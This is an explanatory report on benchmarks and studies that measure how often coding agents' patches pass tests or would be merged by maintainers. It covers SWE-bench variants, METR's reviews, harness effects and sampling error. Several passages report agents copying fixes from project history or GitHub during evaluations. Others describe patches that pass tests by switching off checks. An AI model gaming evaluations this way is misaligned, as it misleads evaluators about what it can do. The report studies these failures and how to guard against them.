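# Measuring and forecasting how often coding agents produce mergeable code changes

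## What makes a code change mergeable, and who decides?

Coding agents are AI systems that read a software project's files, edit them and run commands to check whether the edits work. A change is mergeable if the people in charge of the project would accept it into the official version of the code. Researchers and AI companies measure how often agents produce mergeable changes, and forecasters extrapolate from those measurements to estimate when agents could handle most routine programming with little help.

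Mergeability is harder to measure than it sounds because it depends only partly on passing tests, which a computer can run in minutes. It also depends on the judgement of particular people working under their project's own rules.

### From bug report to merge

Suppose a Python library has a function that rescales a column of numbers so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. It subtracts the smallest number from each entry, then divides by the range (the largest number minus the smallest). A user runs it on a column where every entry is 7. The range is zero, so the division fails and the user's program stops with an error.

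The user describes the problem in an issue, an entry in the project's public list of bugs and requests. Many open-source projects keep this list and their code on the website GitHub. In their rulebook, *Contributing*, the maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn ask for a short code snippet that reproduces the bug and for the version numbers of the software involved. They also ask people not to submit a fix until the project has confirmed the problem and agreed on how to solve it.

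A volunteer then copies the project and edits the copy. The set of edits is called a patch. Here, three lines might be enough to make the function return zeros whenever the range is zero. A bug fix should also include a test, a small program that checks the behaviour automatically. This test would run the function on a column of 7s and compare the result with a column of zeros. The maintainers of scikit-learn want such a test to fail on the old code and pass on the new. A test that passed on both would give no evidence that the patch had fixed anything.

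The volunteer submits the patch as a pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. Its web page shows the edits line by line, the discussion and the results of automated checks. These checks typically run the project's existing tests and look for formatting errors. At scikit-learn, one check fails if no test runs the newly added code.

A reviewer then reads the patch and makes one of the three decisions described in GitHub's *Pull request reviews*: comment, approve, or request changes. If the reviewer requests changes, the volunteer revises the patch, the checks run again, and the reviewer reads the new version. Some pull requests go through this process several times. Eventually somebody either merges the pull request, which makes the patch part of the project, or closes it without merging.

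On GitHub, anyone who can read a project's code can review a pull request, but merging it requires further permission. OpenStreetMap's *Project Roles* says that, for one project, anyone may review but only maintainers may merge. The term "maintainer" doesn't always mean this, and Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project* leaves the definition to each project. For measuring merge decisions, the relevant meaning is a person with the authority to merge changes. The decision may still involve more than one person. For example, scikit-learn requires approval from two core developers.

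### What reviewers check besides whether the code works

A different patch for the same bug might catch any error inside the function, whatever the cause, and return zeros. The new test would pass, because a column of 7s would now give zeros. But a user who passed in a column of names by mistake would also get zeros, where the old code would have stopped with a useful error. Unless the project already had a test for that mistake, the patch would pass all the automated checks, but a careful reviewer would send it back.

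The scikit-learn review checklist starts with whether the project wants the change at all and whether its benefits justify the work of maintaining it. A fix for a crash easily meets both criteria, but a patch that adds four options for handling constant columns might not, even if it works well. Contributors should also leave unrelated code alone. If an agent fixes a division error and also reformats the rest of the file, the reviewer has to find three important lines among several hundred.

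Reviewers check the tests as well as the code. If the tests cover a column of 7s, a reviewer might also ask for a column with a single entry or one with missing values. Reviewers also look for clear names, useful comments and no needless repetition. If the library already has a helper function for safe division, adding a second one means that whoever maintains the code later has to keep the two consistent.

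Whether a change fits the project's design is harder to test. If the library's other rescaling functions leave constant columns unchanged, a function that returns zeros would pass its own test but be inconsistent with them. Effects on other code can be just as hard to see. Another part of the library may rely on the old error to skip constant columns, and after the fix it would stop skipping them. Projects also try not to break their users' programs. When the scikit-learn developers rename a public function, they keep the old name working for two releases and show a warning.

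Mergeability is often a matter of degree. Scikit-learn's reviewer guidance describes code review as mainly a way to reduce risk, and states that the line between an objective improvement and a subjective quibble isn't always clear. Two competent maintainers can therefore reach different decisions on the same patch.

A patch can also be rejected for reasons unrelated to its contents. The maintainers of scikit-learn ask people not to submit pull requests from fully automated tools. Anyone who uses AI tools must disclose it, and must have reviewed, understood and tested the code. If a pull request appears to break this policy, the maintainers close it without review, so even a perfect patch from an unsupervised agent would count as rejected.

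### The agent is an AI model plus a harness

A coding agent is an AI model (a trained language model such as Claude Opus 4) running in a loop with software called a harness. The AI model cannot open a file by itself, so the harness gives it tools, along with instructions and limits. For the rescaling bug, the harness would first send the AI model the text of the issue and a list of available tools. The AI model might respond with a request to search the project for the rescaling function. The harness would run the search, add the result to the conversation and send everything back. The AI model would then send further requests to open the file, change three lines and run the tests. The loop continues until the AI model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on time, steps or cost. The patch is the set of edits in the files at that point.

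*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) divides the harness into a control loop, a tool interface and context management, and any of these can affect whether the patch is correct. For example, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe the tools in a harness called SWE-Agent, whose file viewer shows only 100 lines at a time. An AI model that handles such tools badly can fail a task it might have solved with different ones. In some harnesses, the control loop has the AI model draft several solutions and submit only the best, which costs more and raises the score.

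Context management matters because an AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness has to shorten or drop some of it. If it drops the file that contains the safe-division helper, the model may well write a second one. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the model fixed and changed how the harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work. When space was tight, this affected how many tasks the agent solved. Lewis concluded that evaluators should test the model and harness as a single unit, and Anthropic describes agent evaluation the same way.

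It is less clear how much the harness matters in practice. In June 2025 Brand and Denain judged it as important as the AI model. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, also reran the same harness unchanged, a control that earlier comparisons had lacked. Swapping harnesses changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. There were exceptions, and a harness that helped one AI model could hurt another, so it is risky to correct a score for "the harness effect" with a single number. It is safer to report the AI model and harness together, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* does by listing the harness with each result in its data.

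### Four ways to measure success

The test pass rate is the share of tasks on which an agent's patch passes an automated grader, a program that runs a fixed set of tests. The best-known source of such tasks is SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 past issues from Python projects. The maintainer merge rate is the share of patches that maintainers tell researchers they would merge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured this rate using patches for 95 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

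A mergeability score is meant to reflect maintainers' standards without requiring them to review every patch. Maintainers write a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) in advance, and software applies it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. The GitHub merge share is the share of agents' actual pull requests that people merged. Researchers compute it without running an experiment, using records such as the *AIDev* dataset (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which was assembled from the public activity of five agents.

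| Measure | Who or what judges | Tasks included | Second attempt after feedback? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test pass rate | An automated grader | A fixed set of past issues that people have already solved | No |
| Maintainer merge rate | Maintainers taking part in a study | A sample of past issues | No, in METR's study |
| Mergeability score | Tests, scripts and an AI model, using a rubric that maintainers wrote | Tasks that maintainers designed around their own projects | No; FrontierCode averages five separate runs |
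| GitHub merge share | Whoever can merge in that project | Whatever work people gave to agents | Often, and people may edit the patch themselves |

The patch that catches every error would fare differently under each method. It passes the automated grader if no test gives the function a column of names. In a study, a maintainer who spots the flaw rejects the patch, and the rejection is final. Under a rubric, the result depends on whether the rubric's author foresaw the problem and made it a blocker. On GitHub, a reviewer could point out the flaw, the agent could fix it in ten minutes, and the change would be recorded as merged.

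GitHub records are also hard to interpret because nobody designed them as a measurement. With GitHub's own agent, Copilot, a maintainer typically assigns an issue to the agent, while developers invoke OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that those three also open pull requests from the account of the developer who launched them, so the person who decides on the merge can be the person who instructed the agent. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) found cases where people closed pull requests because they duplicated other work or had become inactive, and where reviewers added their own corrections before a merge. In such cases, the outcome is not a clear measure of the quality of the agent's code.

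### How precise is a percentage?

Any of these rates comes from a limited number of tasks, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different number. Say an agent succeeds on about 30% of 95 tasks. If the tasks are independent draws from a large pool, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate for the whole pool) is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 95) ≈ 0.047,

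where p is the success rate and n the number of tasks. That is 4.7 percentage points (pp), the unit for differences between two percentages. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, here from roughly 21% to 39%. Over many repeated samples, intervals built like this would contain the pool's true rate about 95% of the time.

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. With 500 tasks, the same 30% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

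The difference between two agents' rates is less certain than either rate alone, because both rates have sampling error. If one agent scores 30% and another 40%, each on its own sample of 95 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 6.9 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a 10-point gap. Giving both agents the same tasks usually reduces the uncertainty, because an unusually hard batch lowers both scores. Running each task five times averages out variation between runs, but the sample still has only 95 tasks.

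The formula often underestimates the real uncertainty, because tasks from one project tend to resemble each other and a single strict reviewer can lower a whole batch of results. And if the pool contains only small bug fixes in Python, adding more of them won't show how well the agent handles a large redesign in another language.

### Why forecast these rates?

One reason to forecast how often agents produce mergeable changes is to plan software work. If a team gives an agent 100 small tasks and 30 of the patches are mergeable as they stand, people must read all 100 and then repair or redo 70. If 90 are mergeable, only 10 need repair, but people must still read all 100 unless the team trusts the agent enough to check only a sample. A manager deciding whether to hire programmers or reviewers next year would want to know which case to expect, and could badly misjudge the amount of repair work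 from a test pass rate alone.

The other reason has to do with AI research, much of which consists of writing code to train AI models, run experiments and analyse the results. If agents could produce that code with little human correction, a laboratory could try more ideas with the same staff, and some of those ideas would go into better agents. People who want to know how soon AI could automate AI research therefore watch these rates closely. METR advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence rather than as decisive. A forecast for AI research has to assume that the rate will keep rising and that success on the measured tasks carries over to research code. It also has to assume something about work that never appears in a pull request, such as choosing which experiments to run.

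## What do automated tests on real repositories measure?

SWE-bench and its successors turn past changes to real repositories into tasks for agents. An agent passes a task if its patch satisfies the tests that came with the original change. Many of the problems with these benchmarks arise because the people who wrote those tests were checking one particular patch and had no reason to plan for others.

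### From merged pull request to task

To build the original *SWE-bench* benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the rest of its changes, and kept it only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

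Grading an agent on one of them works as follows:

1. Restore the project to its state just before the pull request.
2. Give the agent this old code and the text of the issue, but not the tests or the golden patch (the human-written patch that the project merged).
3. When the agent stops, apply its patch to the old code.
4. Add the tests from the original pull request and run two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the golden patch, so they check the fix. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the golden patch, so they check that the agent hasn't broken something else.
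5. Count the task as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

One task comes from sympy, a Python library for algebra. Its function kernS turns text into an algebraic expression. A user reported that kernS crashed on the text "(2\*x)/(x-1)" because the code tried to use the variable kern before giving it a value. An agent might run the user's example to see the crash, find the faulty line and make the function skip it when kern has no value. The fail-to-pass test calls kernS on the same text and checks that the result equals 2\*x/(x-1). The old code crashes, so it fails this test, while a working fix passes. The pass-to-pass tests check that sympy still does correctly what it did before.

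This is one of the better tasks, because the issue is clear and the test matches it. But a patch would pass the new test if it handled only this exact text and still crashed on "(3\*x)/(x-1)". SWE-bench runs a median of 51 tests of existing behaviour per task, but in about 60% of tasks only one test checks the fix itself.

In the first tests, in 2023, Claude 2 did best of the AI models that Jimenez and colleagues tried, but it solved only 1.96% of the tasks. It had no tools for exploring the project, so it wrote each patch from files that a search program chose.

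### How SWE-bench Verified rose and wore out

Some of the original tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a scikit-learn user points out that a function ignores its "copy" option. The project fixed this by adding a warning that the option would be removed, and the hidden test requires the exact wording of that warning. The maintainers chose the wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent never sees.

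To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI excluded it if any of them reported a serious problem. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. Overall, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI selected 500 of the rest, from the same 12 projects, and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

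The tasks that passed screening are mostly small. Brand and Denain found that 87% are bug fixes and that the screeners estimated about 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

Scores on *SWE-bench Verified* rose quickly. By June 2025, Claude 3.7 had reached 62.3%, or 70.2% with a custom harness. The best reported score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. The testing company Vals AI, which runs nearly all models in the same minimal harness, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on September 1, 2026, and two other models above 96%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models, because scores this close to the maximum can't distinguish between those models.

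### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI had already stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. One of its reasons was false negatives, which are correct patches that fail the tests. (A false positive is a wrong patch that passes.) OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its AI model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

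- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details the issue never mentioned. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named get_annotation. A correct patch that uses any other name fails immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One sympy pull request fixed three issues, but the task describes only one of them, and the tests check all three.
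- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong AI model kept failing. Tasks with unfair tests are likely to end up in that group. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 after inspecting 40 unsolved tasks.

### Contamination and leaked solutions

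OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that AI models had seen tasks or their answers in training. This is hard to avoid because the projects in SWE-bench and their fixes are public. OpenAI checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the golden patch or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. When given part of a sentence from one Django issue, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the new condition exactly.

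Contamination can also help an AI model pass an unfair test. The tests for another Django task require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1, and decided to implement it. An equally skilled programmer who had never seen Django's release notes would probably have failed. OpenAI's probes show that AI models remember some of the answers, but they don't measure how much this raises the models' scores.

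An agent can also find an answer during the test. If its copy of the project includes later history, the fix may be there, and an agent with internet access may be able to download the repaired code. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, collected examples of agents doing this. To prevent it, CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* hides the project's history and blocks access to GitHub. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* removes all history after the original issue and allows no network access. Some researchers also count suggested fixes in the issue text as leaks, but Brand and Denain disagree because real bug reports often include them.

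The 97.0% score is therefore hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so if OpenAI is right that 82 tasks are flawed, the model passed at least 67 flawed ones. It may have used the project's conventions to infer what the tests required, or memorized the answers, or the auditors may have been too harsh. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### How many passing patches are wrong?

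False positives are harder to count, because somebody has to show that a passing patch is wrong. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 passing patches from three agents. The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

They then used an AI model to write tests on which the agent's patch and the golden patch gave different results. They found such tests for 29.6% of the patches. In one sympy task, for example, a safety check wrongly rejected valid points as having imaginary coordinates. The golden patch corrected the check, but the agent's patch switched it off in the situation the user had described, so sympy would accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

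A patch that gives a different result may still be correct, since the issue may not specify the right behaviour. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that 22 were incorrect, 4 were correct and 51 were uncertain. Counting only the 22 as wrong, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of all passing patches were incorrect and that these patches raised the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. If the 51 uncertain patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

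Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the grader in *UTBoost*. They generated extra tests and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were insufficient. In one task from the plotting library seaborn, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test removed values from both columns, so a patch that stopped with an error when only one column had gaps still passed. They also found bugs in the program that reads the test results, which sometimes mistook a line of description for the name of a test. Reading the results correctly exposed 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passes.

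Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more aggressively in *SWE-ABS* and found many more errors. They had an AI model write plausible patches with deliberate mistakes, then write tests to catch any that passed the existing tests. The strengthened tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025, while the UTBoost tests rejected only 1% of the same patches. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

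In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. Some of the missed cases are fairly obscure. One Django task involves passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it couldn't catch the 25 patches that would fail if the password were stored as a number.

Stronger tests can create new false negatives. The SWE-ABS researchers found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the golden patch, and they corrected these tests by hand before calculating the 19.8%. Without those 53 tasks, the tests rejected 15.2% of the patches. A false positive rate of 10–20% therefore seems plausible for agents from 2025 and earlier, but it may not hold for newer agents that score above 95%.

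The two kinds of error partly cancel out. Suppose an agent passes 80 tasks out of 100, but 16 of the passing patches are wrong and 10 of the 20 failing patches are right. The agent has solved 80 − 16 + 10 = 74 tasks, so its score is only 6 points too high, although the grader misjudged 26 patches. We can't correct real scores this way using the published figures, because the studies of false positives count patches, while OpenAI's audit counts tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch and doesn't establish how often they did.

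### SWE-bench Pro

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) try to fix several of these problems by using larger tasks from less familiar code. They gathered 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and some of the tasks would take a professional hours or days. The reference patches change an average of 107 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 33 lines across 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench.

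Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* guards against contamination mainly through its choice of projects. Its open-source tasks come from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. Scale Labs hopes this will discourage AI companies from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from startups' private code. Experts also rewrote the task descriptions and added requirements so that an agent wouldn't have to guess what the tests expected.

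GPT-5 had the best score on the public tasks in September 2025, at 23.3%. When models were compared on public and private code, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on public code and 14.9% on private code, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Familiarity with the public code could explain these gaps, but so could harder private tasks.

Within eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen to 80.3%. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents with a final human check found 27.4% of the public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. The Decoder describes a task that asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete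 patch could pass, which was the main flaw in 4.1% of the tasks according to the first review and 9.4% according to the engineers.

The SWE-ABS results support the same conclusion. The SWE-ABS tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points on a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. Making the tasks harder evidently hadn't made the original tests more thorough. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro in June 2026 because some AI models were copying answers from the projects' history.

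### SWE-rebench

SWE-rebench's developers deal with contamination by continually replacing its tasks with new ones, taken from issues and pull requests created after the AI models' training cutoffs. They run most AI models in the same harness. The task set that Andriushchenko (2026) published in June contains 860 Python tasks, and the developers add more each month. For some tasks, they now give the agent the names and descriptions of functions that the tests call, which would prevent failures like the one with get_annotation.

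In SWE-rebench's April 2026 results, based on 57 tasks from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 64.4%. Vals AI measured the same two models at 78.2% and 75.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination could explain some of the difference, but the tasks and harnesses also differ.

The leaderboard lists an error of ±0.66 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, which is far too small for a sample of 57 tasks and seems to reflect only the variation between repeated runs. The standard error from the choice of tasks is about 6 points. The top ten models all score between 60% and 65.3%, so even though they get the same tasks, their order could easily change with a different month's tasks. Tasks also don't stay fresh, so scores from different months aren't directly comparable.

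### The same AI model can get different scores

A score also depends on the harness, the number of attempts and the budget. Each row below compares two setups for one AI model:

| AI model and benchmark | First setup | Second setup | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, SWE-bench Lite (300 simpler tasks) | Early harness that retrieves files: 2.7% | CodeR harness: 28.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench Pro | Command line only: 50.5% | OpenAI's Codex harness: 54.7% | CAIS |
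| GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-bench Pro | Command line only: 37.4% | Codex: 52.1% | CAIS |
| GPT-5.5, SWE-bench Verified | Command line only: 82.6% | Codex: 76.4% | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-rebench | One attempt: 62.3% | Any of five attempts: 75.4% | SWE-rebench |
| GPT-5 (high effort), SWE-rebench | Limit of 80 steps: 36.3% | Limit of 160 steps: 38.3% | SWE-rebench |

OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, 7 points above the lowest figure for that model. Codex helped GPT-5.4 but seems to have hurt GPT-5.5. Part of the reason may be that GPT-5.5 did less work in Codex. Vals AI's Codex runs cost $0.65 and took under two minutes per task, compared with $1.36 and seven minutes in the minimal harness.

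Extra attempts can change the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro is seventh on SWE-rebench with one attempt, but first if a task counts as solved when any of five attempts passes. The benchmark uses hidden tests to identify the successful attempt, whereas a developer with five candidate patches and no such tests would have to work out which one was right.

Changes in testing method can also raise scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits (caps on how much text an AI model can read and write), and scores rose significantly. It re-ran important models and left the older results out of its main chart. Combining the old and new scores would have made this increase look like an improvement in the models.

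### What a pass rate can support

With the tasks, harness and budget held fixed, a pass rate can still rank AI models that are far apart on the same kind of work. In Vals AI's minimal harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.4% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%. Flawed tests are very unlikely to explain a gap of 43 points. Smaller gaps are less reliable. After SWE-ABS strengthened the tests, the new ranking of the 30 agents correlated at 0.82 with the old one (1 would mean an identical order), but several leaders changed places.

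Model rankings may also differ on other kinds of work. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, tested seven AI models on 100 tasks that engineers had written for the benchmark, from 87 projects in 11 languages. The median golden patch changes 471 lines. Before using a task, Pigott checked that its grader gave full marks to the golden patch and none to the unchanged code. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0% and Grok 4.6 scored 32–34%, although Grok 4.6 had led by 95.6% to 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified. These scores include partial credit, and Pigott chose tasks that current AI models found difficult, so they aren't directly comparable with test pass rates. But the reversal suggests that skill at small Python fixes is a poor predictor of performance on large changes in unfamiliar code.

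A pass rate also can't show what share of an agent's patches a project would accept, because maintainers reject many patches that pass.

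## How many test-passing changes would maintainers merge?

METR has run two studies in which people judged whether agents' patches were good enough to merge. For the first, in August 2025, its own staff reviewed 15 patches for fairly large tasks. For the second, published in March 2026, maintainers reviewed several hundred patches for small tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

### The first study: 18 larger tasks

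Earlier in 2025, METR had run a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools. This was surprising because the best AI models could pass the tests on 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The result would make more sense if patches that passed the tests still needed a lot of work.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 issues from the trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing library. The projects' own developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours.

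An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic harness attempted the issues without seeing the tests. The researchers discarded several runs in which it found the human solution on GitHub. In the remaining runs, it passed all of the original author's tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). The researchers then picked one run per task at random and had time to review 15 of them. Four of these patches had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was mergeable as written.

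The reviewers checked each patch for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Patches that passed the tests | Patches that failed the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
| Too few tests | 4 of 4 | 10 of 11 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 3 of 4 | 8 of 9 (two tasks needed none) |
| Formatting or typing errors | 3 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Other quality problems, such as long-winded or brittle code | 2 of 4 | 7 of 11 |

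Apart from the core function, the passing patches had about as many problems as the failing ones. Every patch had at least three of the five problems, and at least two even without counting missing tests.

One of the tasks was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji into its component characters. The agent's function did the same job as the human-written one, but it was longer, contained unnecessary input checks, and counted the symbols with new code although the library already had a function for that. The patch also lacked adequate tests and documentation and had formatting errors. METR estimated that fixing all this would take 15 minutes.

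The reviewers estimated that a patch would take 42 minutes to repair on average. For the four that passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers needed for the whole task. So a patch can fail review and still save time, provided that reading the agent's code doesn't take longer than the time saved. The estimates are rough because the reviewers compared each patch with the human one but didn't do the repairs.

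Four passing patches are also too few to support strong conclusions about passing patches in general. If half of all such patches were mergeable, a sample of four would contain no mergeable ones about one time in 16. The reviewers weren't maintainers of these projects, and they knew that an agent had written the code. Both projects have unusually high standards for tests and documentation, so the agent might have done better elsewhere. METR also thought that instructions tailored to each project could narrow the gap.

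### Asking the maintainers

For the second study, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Epoch AI did these runs before it upgraded its harness, and the scores tend to be lower than those the AI companies reported.

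The golden patches for these tasks change about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the first study, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

The researchers uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers either accepted the patch or requested changes and explained why. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They may sometimes have guessed, because AI-written code often has a recognisable style.

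The review differed from normal practice in several ways. The old copies of the projects couldn't run the automated checks for pull requests (continuous integration), so the researchers told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them to manage without the usual tools. The effect on the results is unclear, because a maintainer might miss a bug that the checks would have caught, or might reject a patch over formatting that a contributor would normally have fixed before anyone read it. The maintainers also ignored missing tests, and the researchers removed debugging files that agents had left behind, both of which helped the agents.

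### Patches that fail the tests

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the automated grader. The main results use only the reviews of those 265, and count every patch that failed the grader as rejected. If the tests sometimes fail patches that a maintainer would merge, this rule makes agents look worse than they are.

The other 31 patches, which covered 27 issues, had failed the grader. A maintainer found that the grader had rejected a valid patch for only one of these issues (3.7%). Correcting for this rate barely changed the results.

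That is reassuring but not conclusive. The 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they weren't a random sample. OpenAI's audit also found unfair tests in over half of the tasks that its AI model o3 kept failing. With only 27 issues, a 95% interval for the true rate extends up to about 19%. If maintainers would accept 19% of the failing patches, the agents' average merge rate would rise by about 8 percentage points, because the agents failed the grader on a little over 40% of the tasks. This would close less than a quarter of the gap that METR found before adjusting for noise in the reviews.

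### The golden baseline

To measure how noisy the maintainers' decisions were, the researchers mixed in 47 golden patches, chosen at random from about half of the tasks. The projects had merged all of these patches years before, but the maintainers in the study accepted only 32 of the 47 (68%), a rate called the golden baseline.

The maintainers still saw merit in the golden patches they rejected. They also rated how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable. The golden patches averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them were rated at least 80%. METR concluded that the final decision to accept a nearly finished patch is partly subjective. Standards may also have changed since the original merge, and the reviewer may not have been the person who first approved the patch.

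The researchers adjust for this by dividing each AI model's merge rate by the golden baseline. If maintainers accept an agent's patches for 34% of the tasks, the calculation is

normalised merge rate = 34% / 68% = 50%.

The 50% means that maintainers would have accepted half as many patches as they would have if every patch had been a golden one. They would still have accepted patches for only 34 tasks out of 100. Test pass rates don't change under this adjustment, because all golden patches pass the automated grader, so the researchers divide by 100%.

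The baseline is itself an estimate from a small sample. Its standard error is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 47) ≈ 0.068,

or about 7 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 54% to 82%. With a baseline of 54%, a raw merge rate of 34% would become 63%. With a baseline of 82%, it would become 41%. The intervals that METR reports leave out this uncertainty, so they are too narrow for any normalised figure.

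The baseline could also be too high or too low. Maintainers may have accepted some code because they recognised it as already in the project, which would make the baseline too high and the normalised scores too low. The missing automated checks and the age of the issues probably lowered the baseline, but they also affected the agents' patches, so dividing by the baseline should remove some of their effect. It removes all of it only if these conditions reduced acceptance of good patches by the same proportion whoever wrote them.

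Most golden patches had presumably gone through review before the project merged them, while the agents' patches were first drafts. The study has no sample of human first drafts, so it can't show whether agents write better or worse first drafts than people do.

### How large is the gap?

Averaged over five AI models, the normalised maintainer merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7), and the raw merge rate was 34.9 points below it (standard error 2.2). The two figures differ only because the normalised rate is the raw rate divided by 68%.

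We can use the two gaps to work out the averages behind them. Call the average test pass rate T and the average raw merge rate M. Then

T − M = 34.9
T − M / 0.68 = 24.2.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives M / 0.68 − M = 10.7, so M is about 23% and T about 58%. For every 100 tasks, the agents passed the tests on about 58, and maintainers would have merged the patches for about 23, so they rejected about 60% of the passing patches. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) puts this share between half and two-thirds, depending on the AI model.

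Some of those rejections would have happened even with golden patches. If maintainers had accepted 68% of the 58 passing patches, they would have merged about 39, but they merged 23, about 40% fewer. METR says that "roughly half" of passing patches are unmergeable even after adjusting for noise, which is a little higher than these averages imply.

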